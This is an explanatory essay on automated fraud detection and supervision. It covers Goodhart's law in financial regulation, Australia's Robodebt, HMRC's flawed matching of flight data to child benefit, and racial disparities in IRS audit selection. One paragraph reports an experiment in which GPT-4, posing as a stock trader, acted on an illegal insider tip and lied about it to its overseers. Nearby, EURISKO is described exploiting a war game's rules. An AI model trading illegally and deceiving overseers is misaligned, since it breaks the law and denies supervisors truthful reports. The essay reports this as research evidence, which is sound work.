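The other is the power to override. Chaney's example is a program that sets older people's home-care funding from information an assessor enters. When she wrote, neither the assessor nor a reviewer could change the result. A reviewer could only assess the person again and re-enter the information. If the program is at fault, such a review will repeat the mistake, so Chaney wants outside reviewers to be able to make the decision again by hand.

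Others would limit automation by type of decision. Edward Santow, a former Australian human rights commissioner, and his colleague Sarah Sacher wrote for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) that they would worry less if the government automated only simple decisions with clear criteria. They object to automating decisions that require discretion, such as how much support a disabled person needs. This limit seems sensible, but it isn't enough, because Robodebt also used simple rules.

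Support for placing conditions on automation extends beyond Australia and beyond politicians. The UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, would make public authorities assess the impact of automated systems and meet transparency standards. Australia's Ombudsman has published guidance on automation since 2007, though Chaney notes that agencies are free to ignore it. The IRS's watchdog criticised the agency's models but did not ask it to stop using them.

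An agency can meet the conditions on paper without achieving their purpose. Spending half an hour on each of the imaginary agency's 67,000 flags would take 33,500 hours, or about 20 people working full-time for a year. If the agency assigned only two people, they would have three minutes per flag, and the agency could still say that a human had checked every one.

### A supervisor that looks effective

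Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada worry about a different failure, in which the supervisor's figures look good while the supervised parties evade supervision. They start from Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1974 and which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once an authority uses it for control, because people change their behaviour. Regulators, for example, treat a bank's capital as a sign of safety. Yet before the 2008 crisis, the reported capital of institutions that later failed gave no sign of trouble, as Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) recall in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*.

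AI may make this worse by helping firms find the gaps in a rule. The two economists give the example of EURISKO, a 1980s program that won a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships to keep the rest of its fleet manoeuvrable. The organisers changed the rules after each of its three victories, but they solved the problem only by telling its creator that he and his program were no longer welcome, an option a financial regulator doesn't have with banks.

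The imaginary welfare agency shows why an office might not notice. Its tool used to catch 18,000 of 20,000 wrong claims, and this year it catches 9,000. The checks may have deterred half of the offenders, leaving 10,000 wrong claims, of which the tool misses 1,000. Or half of the offenders may have learned to write claims that the tool never catches, so there are still 20,000 wrong claims and it misses 11,000. The tool correctly flags 9,000 claims in both cases, and the number of false flags hardly differs (49,500 in the first case and 49,000 in the second). The agency could announce that it had halved fraud without knowing whether this was true. If staff checked 10,000 randomly chosen claims, they would find about 100 wrong ones in the first case and about 200 in the second.

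Danielsson and Uthemann doubt AI more for some tasks than for others. They expect it to outperform people at routine supervision, including fraud detection and compliance, because the data is plentiful, the rules are fairly stable and mistakes do little harm. They propose judging each use by whether there is enough data, whether the rules stay fixed, how clear the objectives are, who has authority to decide, who is responsible for misconduct, and how bad a mistake would be.

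Preventing a financial crisis scores poorly on almost every criterion. A typical rich country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43, and each crisis differs in its details, so there is little data to train a model on. A regulator also can't check the model with random audits, as the welfare agency could, because it can't draw a random sample of future crises.

They describe mistakes in routine work as "small". That may be right for the financial system as a whole, but a false debt notice is not a small mistake for the person who receives it.

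By 2025 the two economists were also more worried about individual firms. Writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), the LSE research centre that Danielsson co-directs, they say that AI is very good at finding a transaction that has the same economic effect as another but needs less capital. They add that supervisors have to guard the whole system against attackers who need only one gap, and that supervisors' risk indicators are based on past experience and so may miss new dangers.

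If a bank and its regulator buy the same AI and it advises the bank to do something harmful, the regulator's copy may not detect the harm. About 69% of respondents to the Cambridge survey of financial firms, regulators and others relied on OpenAI, according to The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*. The figure was 76% among industry respondents, so it must have been below 69% among the rest. Sharing a supplier doesn't prove that a bank and its regulator would miss the same problems, since they may give the model different data and instructions. Danielsson and Uthemann nevertheless advise authorities to use different systems from the firms they supervise, and more than one supplier for important questions.

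Some of their concern comes from AI research. They cite an experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, acted as a stock trader. The researchers told it that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal tip. It traded on the tip and lied about this to its overseers, so its explanation would have misled a supervisor who relied on it.

Danielsson and Uthemann still want financial authorities to adopt AI faster, because slow human supervision will fall even further behind firms that use AI. They disagree with the defenders mainly about how much a supervisor's good results prove.

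### Where the positions conflict

If a company offered the imaginary agency a new tool that wrongly flags half as many people, a defender would probably buy it. Chaney would ask who had tested it and whether an official could overrule it. Big Brother Watch would point out that it still searches a million people's records. If Danielsson and Uthemann applied their argument to welfare, they would ask how long offenders would take to adapt.

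The critics' remedies also conflict. Chaney wants agencies to publish how their systems work, including the weight each factor carries, so that outsiders can find mistakes. But dishonest claimants could use the same information to avoid being flagged. She allows exceptions where publication would help people game a system, but wants few of them. In a related case, Danielsson and Uthemann suggest, by contrast, that regulators who test banks' AI should keep the tests partly vague so that banks can't tune their systems to pass.

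The answers to the four disputed questions could move people from one position to another.

| Crux | Whose view depends on it |
|---|---|
| **Error rates** | Defenders and supporters of conditions both need the rate to be tolerable. A low rate would remove some of the campaigners' complaints but not their objection to searching without suspicion. |
| **Limits on data** | Supporters of conditions need legal limits to hold. Alston thinks such assurances are "largely illusory", since a new government or an emergency can end them. |
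| **Real contestability** | The case for conditions rests heavily on this. If reviews seldom correct mistakes in practice, its supporters have a reason to move towards refusal. |
| **Detectable failure** | Reliable detection would answer much of Danielsson and Uthemann's doubt. Without it, the defenders can't show that the tools work. |

Gathering evidence on one of these questions can create problems on another. Random audits show what a tool misses, but they require investigating people whom nobody suspects, which the civil liberties groups object to. A small random sample intrudes on far fewer people than a search of every account, but an audit burdens each person much more.

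## Data matching as evidence: Robodebt and UK child benefit

Data matching is the simplest tool that oversight bodies use, so its mistakes are the easiest to trace. When two records disagree, the person may have broken a rule, one of the records may be wrong, or both may be right and describe different things. In Australia and Britain, agencies demanded money from people, or stopped paying them, before finding out which explanation was correct. The Australian agency had spread a year's income evenly over the year, and the British one had relied on airline passenger data.

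### How Robodebt turned a year's pay into a debt

Australia calculates unemployment and student payments a fortnight at a time. Recipients tell Centrelink, the welfare agency, what they earned in each fortnight, and the payment falls as earnings rise until it reaches zero. High earnings in March don't normally reduce what a person can claim in October.

The tax office, by contrast, knew what each employer had paid a person over a whole financial year. Centrelink had long compared the two sets of records to look for undeclared earnings. When the records didn't match, its staff usually asked the person or the employer for payslips, which show when the person earned the money. From 2015, the scheme that Australians came to call Robodebt replaced most of this work. If a person didn't supply the details, Centrelink divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings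 for every fortnight.

Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and spends the other 13 on benefit, earning nothing. He reports all this correctly. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every dollar he earns above A$150 in a fortnight cuts his benefit by 50 cents. (The real rules had a second, steeper rate.)

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
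|---|---|---|
| On benefit | No | Yes |
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct cut in benefit | None to cut | A$0 |
| Cut based on averaged earnings | None to cut | A$425 |

His A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, which is A$850 above the limit. Half of that excess is A$425, which adds up to a debt of A$5,525 over 13 fortnights, although he owes nothing. Both records were accurate, but one covered the whole year and the other covered only the fortnights in which he claimed.

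Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight. But people often claim benefits because they have lost a job or can find only irregular work, so the method was least reliable for the people Centrelink used it on. Employers could have confined the averaging to the months a person worked by giving the tax office their start and end dates, but many entered the whole year.

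The method could also miss real debts. If someone on benefit all year earns A$300 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, the simplified rule should cut her benefit by A$75 in each fortnight she works, or A$975 in total. Averaging puts her earnings at A$150 every fortnight, which is exactly the limit, so it produces no cut, and the software would have found no debt if she had hidden those earnings.

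### Who had to prove what

Checking payslips was slow, and Centrelink's staff had managed about 20,000 reviews a year. At its peak, Robodebt started about that many in a week, because it left recipients to do the investigating.

Letters told people that the tax office's income figure differed from what they had reported and asked them to confirm or correct it online. Some letters asked about jobs from five or more years earlier, although Centrelink had once advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some went to old addresses. If people did not reply, or confirmed the annual figure without realising that the dates mattered, Centrelink averaged their income and sent a bill, often with a 10% penalty. It could then take their tax refunds or send debt collectors.

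Because the government was claiming a debt, the law required it to have evidence that the debt existed. If a person couldn't find a payslip from 2011, the agency still had no proof that he owed money. Treating his silence as confirmation made the scheme cheap to run, but it also hid the error, because honest people who gave up looked the same in the records as people who did owe money.

### Advice and rulings that did not stop it

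Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. An early briefing told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the scheme would need a change in the law. The 2015 cabinet proposal said that no change was needed. The royal commission found that Morrison, who later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the advice had changed. He rejects this finding.

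The Ombudsman investigated in 2017, after the first wave of complaints. The commission found that officials set out to mislead him about the legal position. By then the department's lawyers had written a second opinion, which allowed averaging only as a last resort when no better information was available. The scheme used averaging routinely, in hundreds of thousands of cases.

From March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an averaged income did not prove a debt. He also held that recipients had no duty to disprove one. A ruling at that level decided only the case at hand, and the tribunal did not publish it. Centrelink accepted these losses without appealing, so the scheme stayed the same for everyone else. An appeal would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal, which published its decisions, and other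 recipients could have cited the result.

In August 2018, a private law firm told the department in a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful. The department never asked for a final version. The prospect of a public judgment ended the practice. Two recipients sued in 2019 with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The agency recalculated the first recipient's debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. The second, Deanna Amato, had lost a tax refund of about A$1,700 to an alleged debt. The agency recalculated her debt too and found she owed less than two dollars, but her case went on.

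The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded in September 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In November, almost five years after the first warning, the government stopped relying on it. The government also agreed to court orders declaring Amato's debt invalid because the information before the agency could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the money.

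### What Robodebt cost

The government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, according to Justice Bernard Murphy. He approved a class action settlement in June 2021 and called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration".

Some recipients borrowed money or sold possessions to pay debts they did not owe, and many told the commission that the letters had made them feel like criminals. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men, Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick, who died by suicide after the agency pursued them for debts. It thought there had been other such deaths, but the number cannot be known because the agency did not keep count and a death rarely has one cause.

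The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It blamed ministers who had not asked about the law, and senior officials who knew enough to doubt the scheme and kept quiet. The scheme was meant to save money, but by the commission's account it cost the government about A$565 million more than it brought in.

In 2020, the government promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the outstanding debts. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs. After the commission published evidence about what officials had known, the claimants tried to reopen the case. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay them another A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval. That brought the compensation agreed by 2026, excluding refunds, to A$587 million, or about A$1,360 each if spread evenly over 433,000 people.

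### How the UK matched flights to child benefit

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax office, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants normally have to live in the UK. After the first claim, they don't have to confirm this until the child turns 16, so a family that emigrates without telling HMRC can keep receiving money for years. HMRC once estimated that this cost £10 million to £30 million a year.

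*HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, describes how HMRC used international travel data held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. HMRC sent claimants' names, dates of birth, addresses and National Insurance numbers to the Home Office, which compared them with airline data and returned a list of people who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks. HMRC staff removed some obvious mistakes, then immediately stopped payments to everyone left on the list and sent them letters asking for proof of residence within a month. If a claimant did not answer, HMRC ended the benefit.

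HMRC knew that the travel data could not prove where somebody lived. So in a pilot between March and December 2024, experienced staff looked up each flagged claimant in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers report wages and deduct tax. If a claimant had kept working for a UK employer during or after the supposed absence, HMRC did not pursue the family.

The pilot began with a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The table compares its results with those of the first full rollout, as the National Audit Office counted them in April 2026.

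| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by PAYE records | 527 (13%), before any letter | 5,327 (22%), after payments had stopped |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

HMRC considered the pilot a success because 61% of the 3,656 families whose payments it stopped were ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. HMRC took this as support for stopping payments first. But the other 39% were eligible and lost their payments while they proved it.

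Base rates explain why so many flags were wrong. The matching wrongly flagged only about 1% of the eligible families in the sample, but HMRC found only about 1% of the sample ineligible, so there were nearly as many wrong flags as right ones. Before the rollout, HMRC reassured itself that the scheme would affect less than 1% of eligible Child Benefit recipients (1% of 6.9 million families is 69,000), and that they would face a "small additional administrational burden".

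### The check that HMRC dropped

HMRC had planned to give the rollout to experienced staff from another benefit that was closing, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading PAYE records takes judgement, because a payment may be a pension from a former employer, or wages from an international firm for work done abroad. At a workshop in May 2025, operational and policy staff decided that this was too hard for the temporary staff and moved the PAYE check to the end of the process, after HMRC had stopped the child benefit payments.

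The same workshop lengthened the letter to 14 pages and 73 questions for trips to most European countries. Claimants who had gone elsewhere got a six-page letter. HMRC believes most of the families received the long version.

A third change was accidental. The Home Office had searched for absences in the previous 12 months during the pilot, but searched the previous five years during the rollout. HMRC did not notice until after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants flagged had stayed about the same. With the longer period, the system could flag a mother for an absence that ended before her child was born.

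A cross-government board had to approve the wider use of the data, and it gave final approval in July 2025 based on the pilot. HMRC did not mention that it had already decided to drop the PAYE check, which it regarded as an internal matter unrelated to data sharing. That may be a fair reading of the board's remit, but the pilot's results came from a process that HMRC no longer intended to use.

### Why a missing return looked like emigration

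The UK does not currently collect border-control data on people who leave. Airlines send the Home Office each passenger's details before a flight, and these stay on file even if the passenger never boards. The Home Office collects data on arrivals at the border, but not in the system it uses to share data. The matching therefore relied on airline data alone. Anyone with a recorded flight out and no recorded flight back was presumed to have stayed abroad.

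Many innocent trips could produce that pattern. A family could fly to France and come home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, neither of which the data covered. Someone living in Belfast could fly out from there, return to Dublin and drive home across a border without passport checks. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and 744 (90%) turned out to be eligible.

Others had never left. The Detail, a Belfast news site, investigated the scheme with the Guardian. Its article *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a woman who did not board her flight because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate. Another missed a trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis. Some claimants had taken a short holiday and flown home, and neither the Home Office nor HMRC has fully explained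 why there was no record of their return.

Robodebt started from a true figure, the person's income for the year, whereas HMRC treated a gap in its information as a fact about the claimant. The PAYE check mattered because it added evidence from a source without that gap. An employer's payroll records are independent of an airline's passenger list, so the two are unlikely to be wrong about the same person for the same reason.

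HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because a member of staff decided to suspend each payment. But those staff had little information beyond the travel data that the software had used, so their review did not help much.

### How many families were eligible

By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed that 59% of the 23,794 suspended claims were eligible. Earlier counts were very different. Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson (2025) gave Parliament the November figures in *Child Benefit*, and Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported the December figures. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* covers a March 2026 revision. The latest figures come from a September letter to Parliament by HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026).

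| Date of count | Eligible | Ineligible | Open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2025 | 14,994 (63%) | 1,019 (4%) | 7,781 | Tomlinson |
| 31 December 2025 | 17,048 (72%) | 1,109 (5%) | about 5,600 | Civil Service World |
| March 2026 | about 13,700 (58%) | about 9,600 (40%) | about 500 | The Detail |
| April 2026 | 14,156 (59%) | 9,010 (38%) | 628 | National Audit Office |
| 27 July 2026 | about 14,400 (61%) | about 9,300 (39%) | about 100 | Marks |

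One reason for the changes is the order in which cases closed. Eligible families wanted their money back and answered quickly, while many of those who had emigrated never answered, and HMRC closed their cases only after the deadlines. At Christmas, the scheme would therefore have looked almost entirely wrong. According to Marks, the number of ineligible cases rose from 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February.

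But timing can't explain why the number of eligible families fell by more than 3,000 between December and March. HMRC had made recording mistakes, counting some cases that it had assessed but never opened, according to a summary of its March letter in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The corrected figure for the end of December is 12,800, not 17,048.

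HMRC's and the National Audit Office's figures for April also differ, because the two bodies classify disputed cases differently. HMRC counted about 9,500 ineligible claims that month, and the National Audit Office counted 9,010. The difference is 507 cases that HMRC had reopened at the claimant's request, which the auditors classed as "in progress" and HMRC classed as "ineligible".

The 38% includes error as well as fraud, and HMRC does not say how many families lied and how many moved abroad and forgot to report it. The figure also includes people who never replied. Most of them had probably left the country, since a family living in Britain would usually notice the missing money, but a few may have been ill, or have moved house and never seen the letter. In the pilot, claimants later overturned about 14% of the findings of ineligibility, according to The Detail.

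The 59% is also uncertain, but in the opposite direction, because some ineligible claimants may have got through. It includes 5,327 families whose payments HMRC restored after a simplified PAYE check, which HMRC describes as less robust than the pilot's. From late October, HMRC also let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK. It thinks these calls explain why it found a smaller share of claims ineligible than in the pilot.

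The missing PAYE check explains only part of the difference. If HMRC had removed those 5,327 families at the start, it would have opened 18,467 enquiries and found 49% ineligible, compared with 61% in the pilot. The five-year search and the easier telephone checks probably account for much of the rest, though nobody has separated their effects. The check also wouldn't have helped the other 8,829 eligible families, some of whose parents were self-employed or not working.

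### £60 million, and what it leaves out

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs. That is about £6,300 for each of the roughly 9,500 claims HMRC counted as ineligible. Child Benefit for two children is about £2,300 a year, so the estimate evidently covers more than one year of payments.

The better-known figure, a return of about 14 to 1, was a five-year forecast based on the pilot. The government usually expects 3 to 1 from work against fraud and error. HMRC expected to save £389 million at a cost of £28 million, including some smaller Child Benefit checks. It had hoped to save £128 million in the first year but saved less than half of that. Marks now expects the savings to be lower than forecast, and by the time of the audit HMRC had not worked out what it had spent on putting things right. The scheme might still meet the government's usual standard, because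 the return would be about 3.5 to 1 even if the savings halved and the costs doubled.

None of these figures accounts for the effects on families. A family with two children lost about £45 a week, at 2026 rates, until HMRC restored and backdated the payments. HMRC can't say how long families waited on average. It had settled 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, which left about 1,000 families waiting in the new year. Parents had to find old tickets, bank statements, a letter from the school and a summary of their medical records to get their money back. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls.

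By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. HMRC cites this as a sign that the harm was limited, but it is weak evidence. People had to show a financial loss or distress to get compensation, and those who have just spent weeks proving where they live may not want to start another claim.

The scheme saved £60 million, mostly by ending payments to people who had left the country, and HMRC could have ended those payments after a month's notice. Paying 9,500 ineligible families with two children for one more month would have cost about £1.9 million, or 3% of the savings, even if HMRC had never recovered any of it. Stopping payments first therefore protected little money, and it harmed 14,156 families who were entitled to them. A defender could value their trouble at £500 per family, or about £7 million in total, and still show a net saving, but that compares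 the scheme with doing nothing instead of with giving notice.

HMRC had another reason for suspending payments. An internal report obtained by The Detail said this would have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us". It probably did, because claimants would notice the lost income. But this is a milder form of Robodebt's reasoning, because the agency uses the penalty to make claimants supply the evidence it lacks.

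HMRC corrected course much faster than Australia. It realised in mid-October 2025 that something was wrong, stopped opening cases at the end of the month and had restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. But in the week of 20 October, after it had noticed the problem, it opened 5,240 enquiries, more than in any other week.

### What HMRC changed before it resumed

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, at 50 new cases a week. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC stops any payment, and another month before it makes a decision. Staff check PAYE records first. HMRC also excludes people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, children born after the absence, and families it knows to be eligible under international agreements. The Home Office added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys to its data. The first form now has at most 15 questions, and claimants no longer need letters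 from a school or doctor.

By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. In almost half of the closed enquiries, the claimant was ineligible, which Marks compares with 39% in the first rollout. That comparison overstates the improvement, because HMRC now removes people with PAYE records before it starts counting. A fairer comparison is with 49%, the first rollout's rate if those people are excluded, and the new process has not yet done better than that. Its rate may still rise, since eligible families tend to reply first.

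Eligible families who still receive a letter gain more, because they keep their benefit if they answer it in time. But passenger data still includes people who never boarded, and the PAYE check still misses the self-employed. To make up for lower savings, HMRC also proposes to search for absences over a longer period, as it did by accident in 2025. It promises that this time it will not open enquiries into absences that ended before the claim began.

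### Tests that would have caught each fault

A mismatch between records can justify asking someone to explain it. Whether it can justify more than that depends on how often mismatches have an innocent explanation, which both agencies could have measured before sending any letters.

Centrelink already had thousands of old cases in which its staff had collected payslips. It could have run the averaging on a thousand of them and compared the results with people's actual earnings. This would have revealed cases like the warehouse worker's at once, without involving anyone outside the agency. Centrelink could also have sent the letter to a few hundred people whose fortnightly earnings it had already verified. If honest people failed to reply or couldn't find their payslips, it would have learned not to treat silence as an admission.

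The government needed a final opinion from the Solicitor-General before cabinet approved the plan, because no experiment would have revealed that the scheme was unlawful. When it asked him in 2019, it abandoned averaging within two months. Without that opinion, it could still have appealed against the first tribunal ruling it lost and got a published answer in 2017.

HMRC already had the figures to estimate what removing the PAYE check would do. The check had cleared 527 families in the pilot. Without it, the share of suspended families who were eligible would have risen from 39% to 46%.

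A test for missing return journeys should start with people whose whereabouts are known. HMRC could have picked several thousand claimants with unbroken wages from a UK workplace, asked the Home Office to match them, and counted how many appeared to have emigrated. Sorting the results by region would have exposed the Northern Ireland problem. The pilot might also have exposed it. If Northern Ireland's share of cases was the same as in the rollout, the pilot contained about 145 Northern Ireland cases, enough to notice that most were wrong.

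Anyone who read the dates in the first batch of data, or compared them with the children's birthdays, would have noticed the five-year search. HMRC could have tested the 73-question form by asking 20 parents to fill it in.

HMRC started slowly, which can expose faults that nobody has thought to test for. It opened about 2,000 cases between August and mid-September 2025, then nearly 22,000 more by the end of October. But it made its first eligibility decisions only in October, so it sped up before it knew the outcome of any of the first 2,000 cases.

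## Risk scores in tax and welfare: who gets investigated

A family that HMRC wrongly took for emigrants could send in bank statements or a letter from the school. Someone with a high risk score has no single mistake to correct, because the score means only that her case resembles earlier cases in which something was wrong. Even with race and origin removed from the data, one group may get high scores more often than another because its members break the rules more often, because the office holds worse records about them, or because the office is looking for the kind of breach they tend to commit.

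The most thorough study of the problem is *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), by Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, including economists from the IRS and the Treasury. They examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 ordinary audits that followed. They found that the IRS, which doesn't record taxpayers' race, audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

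### Measuring a gap by race without knowing anyone's race

The researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from the first name, surname and neighbourhood on the return. Public data show how common each name is among Black people and among others, and the racial makeup of each census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people. The researchers combined these data using Bayes' rule. Suppose that 12% of the population is Black, that a man's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others and his surname twice as common, and that Black people are four times as likely as others to live in his neighbourhood. His odds of being Black are then 12/88 × 3 × 2 × 4, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a probability of 77%.

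They used these probabilities to estimate the racial gap in audit rates in two ways. The first counts this man as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one, then compares the average audit rates of the two groups. The averages are 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. This probably understates the gap, because each average includes some people who belong in the other group. The second method fits a straight line to audit rates across the probabilities and takes the difference between its values at 0% and 100%. That gives 1.34 points and probably overstates the gap, since a name or address that raises the estimated probability may also go with a low income, which can attract audits whatever a person's race.

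Let *A* be 1 if the IRS audits a taxpayer, *B* be 1 if the taxpayer is Black, *p* the estimated probability and *D* the true gap. Then:

- averaging gives *D* − E[Cov(*A*, *B* | *p*)] / Var(*B*)
- the straight line gives *D* + E[Cov(*A*, *p* | *B*)] / Var(*p*)

The true gap lies between the two results if both covariances are positive. To check whether they are, government economists matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter register, where people state their own race. Both covariances were positive there, and records from six other states gave similar findings.

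The method wrongly treats names and neighbourhoods as independent clues to race, and registered voters may differ from other taxpayers. But the result barely changed when the researchers used addresses alone, and they found similar gaps in four other years between 2010 and 2018. Errors in guessing race therefore seem unlikely to have produced a threefold difference.

### The same tax credit, three times the audits

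Much of the gap involves the earned income tax credit (EITC), which tops up the pay of low and middle earners. About 19% of taxpayers claimed it in 2014. The credit is "refundable", meaning the IRS pays out any amount above the tax a person owes. The IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers. This policy dates to a 1997 deal in which Republicans in Congress preserved the credit's funding in return for stricter enforcement.

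Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap by Elzayn and colleagues' main calculation. Most of the rest arises because the IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate, 3.00% compared with 1.04% for other claimants. KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates between Black taxpayers* reports the same finding as shares, with Black taxpayers making 21% of the claims and facing 43% of the audits of those claims. The gap was widest for unmarried men who claimed dependents, at more than four percentage points.

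Nearly all of these audits happen by post. The IRS usually holds back the refund until the audit is finished, and it generally refuses the credit if the taxpayer doesn't answer in time. The researchers found almost no racial gap in audits that IRS staff conduct in person.

A program called the Dependent Database selected about three quarters of the audited claims without using race, and nobody reviewed its choices, so prejudiced officials can't be the main cause of the disparity. The researchers also found higher audit rates for Black claimants at every level of underpayment, so differences in underpayment can't fully explain it either.

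### Two taxpayers and two targets

What the program was looking for turned out to matter a great deal. Consider two invented taxpayers who both claim the credit.

Renee works in a hospital laundry and claims tax credits for two nephews. A child counts only if he lives with the claimant for more than half the year, and the boys spent five months with her and seven with their mother. She has received $5,000 in credits that she wasn't entitled to. Paul is a self-employed roofer who lives with his son all year, but he hid $60,000 of his income, which made it look low enough for him to qualify for the credit. He owes $16,000 in tax on the hidden income and has to repay $2,000 in credits.

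A learned risk score ranks tax returns by whatever outcome its designers chose to predict. A score that predicts wrongly claimed credits ranks Renee, who wrongly claimed $5,000, above Paul, who wrongly claimed $2,000. A score that predicts all unpaid tax ranks Paul, who owes $18,000, far above Renee. Both rankings can be accurate, and neither uses race.

The choice affects racial groups differently because their members tend to make different errors. Elzayn and colleagues estimate from random audits that about 27% of Black claimants had claimed at least one child they weren't entitled to, compared with 16% of others. Marriage rates may be part of the reason, because Black couples are less likely to be married and the rules can prevent someone from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if he helps support the child. But large hidden business incomes were about twice as common among non-Black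 claimants. The credit was also capped, at $6,143 in 2014, while there is no limit on how much income someone can hide, so a search for the most unpaid tax leads mostly to people like Paul.

The IRS keeps its selection formula confidential, but public documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who don't qualify for refundable credits.

### What the alternative models showed

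To test other ways of choosing cases, the researchers used about 72,000 audits that the IRS had conducted on randomly chosen taxpayers between 2010 and 2014. They treated the EITC claimants in this sample as a small population whose true errors they knew, and had each method select 1.45% of them, the share that the IRS actually audited. Two of the methods used a model's predictions, and two others used the true amounts, as if the IRS knew in advance what each audit would find.

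| How the cases are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underpayment per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual choices, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | Not comparable |
| Predicted credit errors | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True credit errors | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

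Even with perfect knowledge of credit errors, the IRS would have audited Black claimants at almost twice the rate of others. Better predictions of the same target therefore can't remove the gap, but they could narrow it, because the model that predicted credit errors produced a wider gap than the true errors would have. Missing records are one likely cause of this difference. The IRS uses birth records to check who a child's parents are, and the father's details are missing more often for children whom Black taxpayers claim.

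Changing the target to predicted unpaid tax would have reversed the gap instead of closing it. The IRS would have audited non-Black claimants nearly four times as often as Black claimants. Someone who thinks audits should target the largest unpaid amounts would accept some gap in that direction, since selecting by the true amounts would also produce one, but the predictions produce a larger gap.

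The main practical objection to the new target is its cost. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370 in staff time, against $23 for other claimants, and the new target would raise the share of audits involving such claimants from 3% to 93%. On these figures, the average audit would cost about $345 instead of $33 and involve about $4,200 more in underpaid tax. An agency that could hire more auditors would gain far more than it spent on them. On a fixed budget, however, the IRS could do only about a tenth as many audits and might well collect less in total.

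These averages come from random audits that examined almost every line of a return, so they overstate what a cheap audit, such as a letter about one child, would find. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) used the IRS's internal accounts and found that an extra dollar spent on auditing people with below-median incomes brought in $5, while an extra dollar spent on the top tenth brought in more than $12. The IRS might therefore gain more by moving auditors away from the credit than by choosing better which claimants to audit.

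### What the IRS changed

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's own early findings indicated that it might be auditing Black taxpayers disproportionately. He said the agency was considering a broader audit target than wrongly claimed credits. That September he promised to substantially cut audits by mail of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) and several other credits, according to Accounting Today's *IRS to reduce audits of EITC claimants*.

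TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) reports that the division that handles most EITC audits started 183,607 of them in the 2023 fiscal year and 86,521 in the next, a fall of 53%. This spared many people an audit and should have narrowed the racial gap in audit rates among taxpayers as a whole. But fewer audits don't by themselves make the choice among claimants fairer. If the IRS had audited 53% fewer claimants in 2014 and chosen them in the same way, it would have audited 1.41% of Black claimants and 0.49% of others, which is still a ratio of 2.9.

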